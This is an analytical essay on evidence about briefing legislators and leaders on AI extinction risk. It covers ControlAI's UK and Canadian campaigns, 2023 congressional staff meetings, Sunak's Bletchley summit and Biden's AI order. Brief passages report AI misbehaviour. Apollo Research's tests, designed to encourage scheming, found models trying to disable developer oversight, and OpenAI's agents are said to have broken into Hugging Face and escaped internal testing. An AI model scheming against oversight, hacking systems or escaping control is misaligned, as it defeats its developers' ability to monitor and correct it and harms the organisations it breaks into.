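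The strongest evidence that information can change what a government does comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities.

In one experiment, researchers offered mayors and other local officials the results of studies evaluating public policies. The officials were willing to pay for the results and changed their beliefs after seeing them. They valued studies with larger samples more, but on average they didn't distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries.

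For the other experiment, the researchers invited mayors to a session at the annual convention of Brazil's municipalities. A speaker presented research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and the mayors took home a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, their municipalities were 33% more likely to send such letters, according to Columbia Business School's *Making academic research accessible can lead significant policy*. An earlier version of the paper by Hjort and colleagues reports an increase of 10 percentage points. Together, the two figures imply that the session raised the share of municipalities sending letters from about 30% to about 40%.

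That is a large effect for one talk, and it lasted well over a year. But the policy was especially easy for a mayor to adopt. A letter costs little, brings in money for the mayor to spend, annoys few voters and doesn't need anyone else's approval. The session also paired the evidence with a ready solution, which Kingdon would have expected to help.

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration matches researchers with US congressional offices that want evidence on children and families. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a pilot in which ten offices made 79 requests for briefs, speakers and policy analysis, followed by a randomised trial. According to *Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators*, the trial found that the programme increased the use of research evidence in bills on children and families. The result is useful because it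 comes from Congress itself, and because the offices asked for what they needed instead of receiving a standard presentation. However, a bill can cite research that had no influence on its contents. For example, a legislator who has already decided to expand a childcare programme may add a supporting study to the preamble.

### What level of recognition did each experiment test?

The experiments tested different things, and only the first was about AI:

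| Study | What politicians received | Outcome | Level of recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | An email | Clicks, webinar registration and attendance | A step towards awareness |
| Hjort and colleagues, on evaluation studies | Research results | Beliefs, willingness to pay | Persuaded |
| Zelizer | A short meeting | Cosponsorship, one vote | Saying so in public, and a modest form of acting |
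| Camp and colleagues | A lobbyist's expertise | Two public measures of position | Saying so in public (no effect found) |
| Hjort and colleagues, on tax letters | A talk and a printed summary | Whether the municipality sent letters | Acting |
| Research-to-Policy Collaboration | Help from researchers | Research evidence in bills | Acting, loosely |

None of these outcomes is a good measure of how much a politician prioritizes an issue. Attending a webinar takes an hour, and signing on to a popular bill takes a minute. Neither shows that she would give up time on housing or hospitals, or accept a fight with her party, for the new issue.

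Even the cosponsorships did little to change the law. Only six of Zelizer's sixteen bills reached the floor, and the rest mostly failed because of their cost. One of these would have let students training as military officers keep a state scholarship for longer. Helping such students is a popular cause, but the bill would have cost at least $200,000 a year, and it failed.

### Do the results carry over to extinction risk?

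One could argue that information should work better on AI risk than on veterans' bills, because politicians know less about it. The offices most responsive to the AI emails were also in states that had not yet dealt with the issue. If García Martínez is roughly right about how little UK parliamentarians knew, a clear explanation could make a big difference.

But Zelizer was briefing legislators on a subject that nobody else was talking to them about. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the legislature had closed its veterans' affairs committee a few years earlier. His 15 minutes may have been most of what a legislator heard about a bill before deciding whether to support it. A politician in 2026 hears about AI from companies, constituents, party leaders and the news. One more meeting is a much smaller share of what she hears, and some of the other people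 she meets will tell her the opposite.

The politicians in these experiments also had to accept very little. A legislator doesn't have to change her worldview to agree that student soldiers should keep their scholarships. Only one of the six veterans' bills that reached the floor drew any votes against. Accepting that AI might kill everyone is a much bigger step, and the laws that might follow would impose large costs on some of the world's richest companies. On the scale in the example above, many politicians may start at 2 instead of 7. Several good briefings could then change their minds a lot without producing any cosponsors. A campaign that counted only signatures and bills would wrongly conclude that the briefings had failed.

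The quality of the evidence also matters. The Brazilian mayors learned the results of studies of policies that governments had tried, and they sensibly valued the larger studies more. Nobody can run a trial on human extinction, so the case that AI could cause it rests on arguments, expert judgement and smaller incidents that may or may not be a guide to larger ones. A politician who treats evidence as those mayors did might listen to the experts, see that they disagree, and reasonably decide to wait.

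Stories may not carry over well either. The story about Robert Williams described something that really happened to a named person. In 2021, a story about losing control of AI would have had to be fiction, or close to it, and a politician could easily have dismissed it as a film plot. Campaigners have had better material since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That story is true and fairly easy to tell, but it is about hacking, so a listener could reasonably respond by asking for better cybersecurity.

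In 2021, the ethical and competitive emails did equally well whatever the legislator's party, but that may no longer hold. Jacobson and colleagues, who studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois alongside their survey, found that compromise was common at first, partly because neither party clearly owned the issue and partly because legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts. AI companies and their investors have since funded both sides of the argument in the midterms, so legislators are probably now more likely to ask which side an expert is on.

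This evidence makes it plausible that good information can get legislators to look at AI risk, and that it can move some who are already sympathetic to take a small public step, particularly if the provider isn't selling anything. The experiments give much less reason to expect that a briefing would turn a sceptic into a supporter of strict rules, though none of them tested this.

An experiment on whether briefings about AI risk move legislators would struggle to find enough participants. Suppose researchers wanted to test whether a briefing raises cosponsorship of one bill from 8.1% to 13.5%, the effect Zelizer found. They would need about 510 legislators in each group, or more than a thousand in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The US Congress has 535 members and the House of Commons has 650. State legislatures together have enough members, but they have less power over advanced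 AI.

Zelizer got around this by using several bills, which gave him 1,216 comparisons from 76 people. Researchers could do the same with the AI bills before Congress, if a caucus there were willing to randomize which bills its staff explain to whom. They could also measure something legislators do more often than cosponsor bills. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, measured state legislators' references to research in public discourse, and a similar study could count how often members of Congress mention loss of control in speeches and hearings. Asking members privately what they believe, before and after the briefing, would show whether it had changed the beliefs of those who said nothing publicly.

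## What happens when politicians are briefed face to face on extinction risk?

None of the experiments on legislators involved a conversation about human extinction. The closest evidence comes from ControlAI, the non-profit for which García Martínez briefed UK parliamentarians. It campaigns for a global ban on developing superintelligence, has held hundreds of these conversations, and publishes its own results. Since late 2024 its staff have asked British politicians for a meeting, explained why superintelligence might kill everyone, and then asked them to sign a public statement.

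### From a cold email to a signature

According to lgonza and a co-author, ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began, and only about three of its 9 to 15 staff brief UK politicians. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians who had shown an interest in AI. This was slow, so she also contacted others with no obvious interest, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. She kept writing to those who didn't reply. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her for persisting.

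Two ControlAI staff usually give the briefing, which lasts about 45 minutes. They go through the expert warnings, explain how developers train AI systems and why humans might lose control of them, and ask the politician to support the campaign publicly. Before leaving, they try to get the name of a colleague who might also be interested. Politicians who sign can expect requests to speak about the issue and later to use their powers in Parliament. To help them do so, ControlAI wrote a full draft bill with parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office, according to its *Campaign Statement*.

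The campaigners can also tell whether a meeting worked by asking for a signature. Polite feedback reveals little, so García Martínez pays more attention to whether politicians sign, introduce a colleague or offer to host an event.

### Why names worked better than arguments

García Martínez found that when she opened by saying that AI poses an extinction risk, politicians asked how, and she had to prove it as an adviser from an unknown campaign group. She had more success opening with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and handing over the list of signatories. She says parliamentarians would read down the list and sometimes remark that even Bill Gates had signed. She then only had to explain why the signatories were worried.

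This probably works better because a politician can't judge in 45 minutes whether an AI system could deceive its developers, but she can see at once that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google to warn people, is worth listening to. Names like his also protect her, because she can point to them if a journalist asks why she signed something about human extinction. An adviser has to rely on the authority of people like Hinton, but Hinton can speak with his own, as he did when he gave a briefing in Congress in September 2026.

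Still, this is García Martínez's impression of meetings that included both names and arguments, and she didn't compare them with meetings that left the names out. Belief based on authority may also be fragile. A politician who signs because Hinton is worried has little other reason to keep her position when she learns that LeCun isn't worried.

Her favourite argument is that AI developers should have to prove their systems are safe, as other dangerous industries do. Engineers have to show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load before anyone drives over it, and drug companies have to complete trials before they sell a drug. Politicians follow this easily because they already accept the rule for bridges. Unlike with bridges, however, there is no agreed way to test whether a superintelligence would be safe. A duty to prove safety could therefore amount to a ban, which ControlAI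 would welcome but some of its supporters might not.

She also uses test results. In one experiment from December 2024, the AI testing company Apollo Research gave AI systems a goal and put them in situations where scheming would help them achieve it. Some tried to disable their developers' oversight. The researchers had designed these situations to encourage scheming, so the results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. But they do answer the objection that AI systems can't do such things, and a two-minute video is enough to explain them. Parliamentarians also liked newspaper articles and often asked to keep her copies.

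She advises other campaigners to keep technical detail out of the pitch, because a politician who can't repeat the argument won't speak about it in public. She describes AI as "grown, not built". A politician's party affected the conversation less than she had expected, and less than whether they had a technical background or had worked on regulation.

### How many have signed?

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and about one in three (roughly 24) had agreed to support the campaign. The number of supporters passed 100 in December 2025, according to California Insider. lgonza and the co-author report that it had reached 125 by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. On 30 July, Ahmed (2026) put it at "more than 125" in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

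ControlAI's recruitment of signatories has slowed. It gained about 11 a month between May and December 2025, about 5 a month from then until May 2026, and perhaps hardly any in the next three months, though Ahmed may have been using an old figure. This may be because the most receptive politicians had already signed, or because staff were spending more of their time on legislation.

lgonza and the co-author put the conversion rate at about 48.5%, counting only politicians who didn't already support the campaign when the meeting began. Even if all 160 meetings were of this kind, that would produce only about 78 signatures (160 × 0.485). The other 47 or so, more than a third of the total, must have come without a successful briefing. Emails from constituents account for perhaps 5 to 10 of them. It isn't clear what persuaded the rest. Some may have heard about the campaign from a colleague,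 much as Zelizer's briefings seemed to reach officemates, and others may simply have agreed with it already.

The share of politicians who signed after a briefing also seems to have risen. If a third of the first 70 people signed and the average over 160 meetings is 48.5%, about 60% of the later meetings must have led to a signature. This estimate is rough, because the two counts may not follow the same rules. The briefings may have improved with practice. Joining 100 colleagues is also less risky for a politician than being one of the first to sign, so the rate would be expected to rise if politicians had been keeping quiet because they thought they were alone.

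The post also claims that ControlAI had reached about 8.9% of all UK parliamentarians, which is too high. It would mean the UK has only about 1,400. The Commons has 650 members, the Lords has roughly 800, and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures had 279 between them at the time. That makes about 1,730, so the true share is about 7%. A likely explanation is that the calculation counted the 32 signatories from the devolved legislatures but left the other members of those legislatures out of the total.

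The remaining 93 signatories were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and made up about 7% of MPs and 6% of peers. Peers were no more likely to sign than MPs, even though peers never face voters. But many peers rarely attend and may be harder to reach.

### What did they sign?

The statement's signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing extinction risk a global priority. They welcome specialised AI for science and medicine, but warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They also call on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

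The statement asks for much less than a ban on superintelligence. Strictly speaking, signatories don't even say that they think AI could cause extinction, since its first paragraph only reports what others have said. A Labour backbencher who signs is asking her own government to keep a promise. ControlAI's policy goals go much further, and someone could sign the statement while opposing all of them. When a reader asked García Martínez about these goals, she listed licences for training large models, tracking of the hardware, and a regulator with the power to prohibit superintelligence.

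lgonza and the co-author rate the statement as a "high" commitment. They describe signing an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition, as a low-commitment act that amounts to adding your name to a list. One could say much the same about ControlAI's statement.

The word "extinction" makes signing riskier for a politician than the policy request alone would. Before García Martínez started, people told her that no politician would ever put their name to it. ControlAI also publishes supporters' names and photographs on its website, so they can't keep their support quiet. A signature therefore seems to be good evidence that a politician no longer finds the subject embarrassing, but weaker evidence of what she believes.

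Supporters can also want different things. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that superintelligence was an existential risk. She wanted the government to recognise it as a security threat, and she also wanted "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". These aims are compatible if the British systems stay well short of superintelligence, but a minister could easily make the investment without recognising the threat.

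### A comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether its 125 signatures were impressive. They conclude that ControlAI was at or near the top for speed and had fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. They chose the comparison campaigns themselves and declare their ties to ControlAI as a conflict of interest.

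Three of the eight are reasonably similar because they asked national politicians to support a specific demand. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask sought a climate law from 2005, the People's Pledge sought a referendum on leaving the EU from 2011, and Zero Hour has sought a climate and nature law since 2020. The last two columns below are calculated from the post's figures.

| Campaign | Politicians who signed | Signatures per month | Signatures per year of parliamentary staff time |
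|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 7.8 | 31 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 9.8 | 6 to 12 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 7.3 | 17 to 29 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 3.7 | 22 to 45 |

ControlAI won politicians' support quickly, though the Big Ask was faster. The People's Pledge recruited 87 MPs in a year, while ControlAI recruited about 47 in sixteen months. The rest of ControlAI's supporters were peers and devolved politicians. Very rough staff estimates suggest that ControlAI used its staff more efficiently than the Big Ask or the People's Pledge, though Zero Hour may have done as well or better. Zero Hour also had over 75,000 registered supporters to put pressure on MPs. The other five campaigns are harder to compare. For instance, one collected pledges from voters, and another signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months during the war in Gaza.

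The strongest reason to think ControlAI had a harder job than Zero Hour is that its issue was new, whereas Parliament had already passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency before Zero Hour began. But novelty could also have helped ControlAI, because no party had a fixed position on superintelligence and no organised group was asking backbenchers to refuse to sign.

The Big Ask also got the law it campaigned for. The government announced a climate change bill about 18 months after the campaign began, and Parliament passed it in 2008. ControlAI's campaign had been running for about 18 months by June 2026.

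### Debates, an amendment and a bill

The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk in January 2026. ControlAI credits its own work for them, but it wasn't the only group lobbying on the subject. In written evidence to Parliament, PauseAI UK (2026) reported that it had helped organise a debate on AI safety in December 2025 and coordinated a letter signed by over 60 British politicians. A debate obliges a minister to reply, but it doesn't change the law.

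On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who later introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI had helped draft the amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026). It would have allowed regulations giving a minister the power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The minister would have had to explain the decision to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and practise using it. The government would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence.

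The power was narrower than "kill switch" suggests. The UK can shut down only data centres on its own territory, and Berger describes the country as completely reliant on American and Chinese models. The definition of an emergency also covered only AI systems available to many people in the UK or to essential services. On a plain reading, that would exclude a system that escapes during internal testing, as OpenAI's agents did that July.

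Eleven MPs joined Sobel in sponsoring the amendment: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and an independent. About 47 MPs had signed ControlAI's statement by May, so at most about a quarter of the signatories sponsored the amendment, and fewer if some of the 12 sponsors hadn't signed. Some of the others may not have been asked, but the gap suggests that many politicians who sign a statement don't go on to act on it.

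The Commons debated the amendment on 16 June, along with many others, and Sobel spoke (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). It never came to a vote. MPs voted on three other amendments (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). All three failed, by margins of between 84 and 178, so Sobel's would almost certainly have failed too. The bill then passed without the shutdown power and went to the Lords. In July parliamentarians complained that it had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*, 2026). Writing for PoliticsHome, Sobel urged peers to take up his amendment in the autumn.

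In October, the government proposed its own AI clause for the same bill. ControlAI's campaign may have contributed, since MPs had spent months pointing out that the bill was suitable. But AI agents had broken into several organisations in the meantime, and the government's clause covers inspecting and testing AI, not shutting it down.

Sobel's September bill, which ControlAI drafted, is much closer to what the group wants. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, it would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. The 125 signatories of the original statement didn't endorse any of this by signing, so they can't be counted as supporters of a ban.

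### Canada and the United States

By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries, according to its founder, who posts as Andrea (2026). In Canada, one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. The Canadian Parliament then held a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, which Andrea attributes to these meetings. The witnesses he names include himself and Connor Leahy, who runs ControlAI's US work, as well as researchers and campaigners from allied organisations. Getting a hearing is an achievement because committees have limited time, but when a campaign's allies give much of the evidence, the hearing mainly shows that politicians are willing to listen.

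The Canadian statement is also stronger than the British one. Its signatories, MPs and senators from several parties, want Canada to negotiate an international ban on superintelligence, with checks on compliance, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. This is some evidence that politicians will sign more than a vague call for regulation if a campaign asks them to.

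lgonza and a co-author report that in the United States, the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices in about nine months. Most of these meetings were therefore with staff, who can't vote on bills or sign anything on the member's behalf.

### Congressional staff in 2023

An earlier attempt in Washington shows more about what such meetings can achieve. In May and June 2023, while working with the Center for AI Safety, Akash Wasil had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff, which he and hath discuss in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. He too relied on cold emails, and he found it surprisingly easy to get meetings because AI was suddenly getting a lot of attention and few offices knew much about it.

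Staff were open to the idea that AI could cause human extinction, though Wasil had expected them to laugh at it. Some said they were already worried about AI like Skynet, and two introduced him to the member of Congress they worked for. But their concern rarely led to plans, and many were glad that someone else was thinking about the problem and didn't expect their member to work on it. Wasil points out that a congressional aide may have a hundred priorities, so the most he usually achieved was to move AI risk up the list.

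Wasil estimates that about four of the people he met, three Democrats and a Republican, cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with legislation. That is 6 to 8% of his meetings. ControlAI's rate is 48.5%, but it counts people who agree to a statement, whereas Wasil counted people he thought would put serious work into a bill. If ControlAI used Wasil's standard, its rate would probably be much closer to his.

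Unlike ControlAI, Wasil mostly saw junior and mid-level aides and had no public statement for them to sign. He mentioned loss of control only as one item on a longer list of dangers, and says he would now give it more emphasis. Staff often asked him for draft legislation, which he didn't have. About one office in ten was thinking of introducing an AI bill or playing a major part in someone else's, so a few might have used a draft. ControlAI seems to have avoided this mistake by bringing a request and, later, a bill.

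### Would they have signed anyway?

Nobody knows how many of ControlAI's signatories would have taken a similar position without a briefing. Soon after the campaign began, AI systems became much more capable and were constantly in the news. PauseAI UK also got dozens of politicians to sign a letter about AI safety. But when ControlAI started, Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk, according to lgonza and the co-author. It seems unlikely that more than a hundred British politicians would have produced such a statement on their own within eighteen months.

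The politicians who accept a meeting are also unusual. Andrea writes that ControlAI contacted all UK lawmakers. If so, fewer than one in ten of those contacted had met its staff by May 2026. No one knows how often the others would sign after a briefing. About 1,500 had neither met ControlAI nor signed. Briefing them all would add about 370 names if they signed half as often as those who took a meeting, and about 75 if they signed a tenth as often.

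Self-selection probably doesn't explain everything, because most of the people García Martínez met knew little about AI and can't all have been convinced beforehand. They may well have been more curious or open-minded than their colleagues, though. Andrea says ControlAI often meets politicians who have never heard of the danger and leave as supporters. Some may have agreed partly because it was awkward to refuse in a friendly meeting, so it matters what they do months later, without ControlAI present.

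ControlAI could test this cheaply. It could take the next 160 parliamentarians who accept a meeting, then brief a random half immediately and the other half three months later. Just before the second half are briefed, it could count how many in each group have mentioned superintelligence or loss of control in Parliament since the test began. Both groups would have been interested enough to accept a meeting, which would remove most of the self-selection problem. If 23% of the briefed group and 3% of the waiting group raised the subject, 80 people in each group would be more than enough to detect the difference.

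### Who is missing from the list?

The best-known supporters, including former AI minister Viscount Camrose and former defence secretary Lord Browne, are no longer ministers. ControlAI has had very little direct access to serving ministers. Wasil's meetings in Washington may have had a similar weakness, because the offices that are easiest to get into may belong to members with much less influence than committee chairs.

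No serving ministers are on the list, but this doesn't show that they disagree, because by convention they have to support government policy in public and couldn't easily sign a statement pressing the government to act. Backbenchers can also become ministers, and a few dozen of them can keep raising an issue until the government has to respond. This is slow, and would frustrate anyone who thinks superintelligence may be only a few years away.

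ControlAI has also briefed the prime minister's office. Its figures wouldn't include any adviser it persuaded there, because advisers don't sign campaign statements.

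## How did leaders come to take up AI risk in 2023, and what did advisers do?

An outside expert who wants to warn a prime minister about AI usually needs an adviser to arrange the meeting, while the adviser can raise the subject on any working day. The same access can be used to deliver any message, not only a warning. The New Statesman (2026) describes a British cabinet meeting in November 2024 at which the science minister, Patrick Vallance, introduced Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as his guest. At that meeting, ministers agreed a commitment to AI that the public heard about much later.

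In 2023 several people with this kind of access were worried about an AI catastrophe, and by November both the British prime minister and the US president had acted on AI risk. It is less clear whether the advisers caused this or were simply there when ChatGPT made AI impossible to ignore.

### Downing Street before the summit

Some people in Downing Street were worried about AI well before ChatGPT. James Phillips was one of the "weirdos and misfits" who worked there under Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser. In *Mind games* (2023), he recalls that his team often spoke to researchers at AI companies. The researchers thought they were much closer to superintelligence than the public discussion suggested, and some were frightened by what they were building.

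These conversations don't seem to have changed much. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the government published a white paper calling for light-touch regulation to attract AI companies to Britain, according to Hayward's *Is the government’s approach to AI hardening?* (2023). On 13 May, the computer scientist Stuart Russell complained that ministers still favoured a light touch even though civil servants had warned them of an existential threat, according to LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023).

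Russell's complaint was about regulation, but the government had already begun to spend money. In April it set up a taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to study the most capable AI models. The taskforce was modelled on the unit that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and Matt Clifford, a technology investor who knew the heads of the leading AI companies personally, helped design it. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a PhD student, joined the technology department as an AI policy adviser, also in April.

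### Three accounts of one meeting

On 24 May 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. The published accounts disagree about who warned whom:

| | Official statement, same day | Two people with knowledge of the meeting, January 2025 | Sunak, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brought up the dangers? | Doesn't say, but lists "existential threats" among the risks discussed | Sunak, to his visitors' surprise | The three executives |
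| Where did the summit come from? | Doesn't mention one | The government was already planning it | Sunak told his team the next day that they had to act |

The first account is the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the second is TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), and Sunak gave the third in *AI's Mythos Moment*, on the Tools and Weapons podcast.

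TIME's sources remember Sunak asking why the executives had signed a statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but the Center for AI Safety didn't publish that statement until 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it in advance, or the sources may have misremembered. It is also doubtful that the summit was already planned. Clifford, who later represented Sunak in the preparations, told MPs that the prime minister decided to hold it "in the summer", according to the transcript of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

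Sunak's version has weaknesses too. He was recalling a conversation from three years earlier, and his host was Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. Sunak now advises both Microsoft and Anthropic, which gives him a reason to remember the executives as people who came to warn him. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also traces Britain's AI Security Institute to the meeting. That can be only partly true, because the taskforce that became the institute already had its funding by then. The meeting explains the summit much better, since Sunak announced it about two weeks later.

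The disagreement matters for judging the advisers. If Sunak raised the dangers himself, somebody had probably briefed him well beforehand. If the executives raised them, the advisers' main contribution may have been to get all three executives into the same room, which Sunak calls quite rare. Clifford is an obvious candidate to have arranged the meeting, but that is a guess.

### The taskforce gets to work

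In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, the investor who had popularised the phrase "God-like AI", to chair the taskforce. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the taskforce. The New York Times reports that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, might soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth called the decision to sell "expensive". The sale is good evidence that he wasn't in the job for the money.

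Sunak told a technology conference on 12 June that the three companies would give the government "early or priority access" to their models. According to TIME, his staff were still trying to work out what this meant. They first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would have let the government run and examine the models on its own computers. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, and the government dropped the request. Officials privately conceded that they should never have asked. In November Clifford told MPs that the government didn't need the weights, because it could test a model in the form the public would use.

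He may well have been right about the testing. But the episode also shows the limits of a leader's interest in AI without a law to back it. Officials needed the companies' goodwill to do any testing, so they had little room to insist.

### What happened at Bletchley?

Sunak recalls that some people in Whitehall thought he couldn't organise a global summit on a new subject in about six months. Clifford and Jonathan Black, Sunak's other representative, prepared it in ten weeks. Clifford explained the hurry to MPs by saying that OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, and that he expected the models of 2024 to cost 10 to 100 times as much. More spending had so far produced more capable models, but nobody could predict what a new one would be able to do.

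The British government's scientists were less worried than its prime minister. In October, Sunak was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*). The same month, experts in the Government Office for Science called an existential threat "highly unlikely" but wouldn't rule it out (City AM, *No10*). These positions are compatible, since a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction. The scientists thought such a threat would require AI that could outpace attempts to control it and avoid being switched off.

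On 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley declaration. According to The Week's *When Rishi met Elon*, it acknowledged that the risks of AI were potentially catastrophic, which was roughly the wording Sunak wanted. Clifford told MPs it was the first shared statement of what frontier AI (the most capable models) is and what its risks are. It covered dangers such as terrorists using AI to build a biological weapon, as well as harms to society. The drafters kept it fairly general so that everyone could sign.

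Clifford listed three other results. The governments commissioned a report on the state of the science, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Nine AI companies agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. South Korea and France agreed to host further summits. None of this was binding. When an MP asked about the companies' promise, Clifford said that in theory they could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

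The summit created more mutual knowledge than a private briefing could, because each government saw the others sign. It is less clear what they learned about each other's beliefs. Days earlier, Phillips had written that governments had no consensus on whether AI was a big risk. Signing a general text with no obligations is weak evidence that any of them had since changed its mind.

Sympathetic observers didn't claim much more than this. Ciaran Martin concluded in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the summit "moved the world forward on AI safety". The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* credits Sunak with starting a conversation among governments about risks and rules, but adds that governments were still trying to catch up with the companies.

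### Biden and his deputy chief of staff

In Washington, the key adviser was Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff. President Joe Biden and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, had put him in charge of the administration's AI strategy. *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order* describes how Reed hosted Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and two of Harris's colleagues in the spring of 2023. The public was already worried about plagiarism and job losses, but Reed was beginning to think people weren't worried enough.

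Biden then spent months in meetings on AI. His science advisory council devoted two sessions to it and his cabinet discussed it twice, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023). A Nobel Prize-winning physicist told him how AI might help explain the origins of the universe, and another scientist showed him how it could model extreme weather. Reed said that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". In late October, an Oval Office meeting to finalise an executive order on AI was scheduled for 30 minutes and lasted 70. It took place during the war between Israel and Hamas, in the same week as a mass shooting in Maine and the choice of a new House speaker.

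That is better evidence of priority than any survey answer or signature, because a president's time is scarce. But the account comes from Biden's own staff, who had an interest in portraying him as engaged.

Biden signed the order on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Besides catastrophe, it addressed privacy, civil rights, consumers, workers, innovation and American leadership, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden’s Landmark Executive Order* (2024). Three months after the signing, Reed was convening a council of senior officials to follow it up. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

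### Did a Tom Cruise film change Biden's mind?

The best-known story about the order is that Biden watched *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Reed, who watched it with him, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

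Two days after the signing, an article in Fortune (2023) went further, reporting that the film "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. Reed's sentence doesn't support that. He assumes Biden was already concerned and says the film gave him more to worry about. The film also opened in July 2023, after Reed had begun meeting experts, so it can't have started the White House's work. And a story about a rogue AI doesn't explain why the order deals at length with privacy and civil rights.

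The anecdote is also weak evidence that the film shook Biden. It is a good story about the president and Tom Cruise, so Reed would probably have told it to reporters even if the film had made no difference. At most, the film may have made an abstract danger easier for Biden to picture. That would be consistent with Schiff and Schiff's finding that stories caught the attention of state legislative offices about as well as expert information did.

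### Schumer's forums and the "doomsday" session

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced his own plan for AI in June 2023. He thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow a way to learn about AI, and promised a series of "AI Insight Forums" instead, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*. He ran the closed-door sessions with two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich.

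The eighth of the nine forums, on 6 December, was about long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". Senators spent the first hour on the risks and the second on possible solutions, as Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, explained. The guests included people who disagreed completely:

- Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation behind Yudkowsky and Soares's warnings. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, argued that humans should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI systems, and that the policy playbook of the past fifty years wouldn't work on them.
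- Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and investor, called the fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023).
- Hodan Omaar, the analyst who objected to the phrase "God-like AI", submitted her statement to the same session.
- Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) also lists a venture capitalist from Andreessen Horowitz and a technology specialist from the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation.

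This was a rare chance for senators to hear the case for extinction risk and the best objections to it on the same morning. Asking them how concerned they were before and after could have shown whether the objections changed their minds, but nobody seems to have done so. Schumer told reporters that the panellists had taken a calmer approach than many of the experts who warn about AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. In Schumer (2023), *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, he said everyone could agree that AI left unchecked poses "both immediate and long-term risks". Bourgon and Ng could probably both accept that statement, so it is weak evidence of what the senators concluded.

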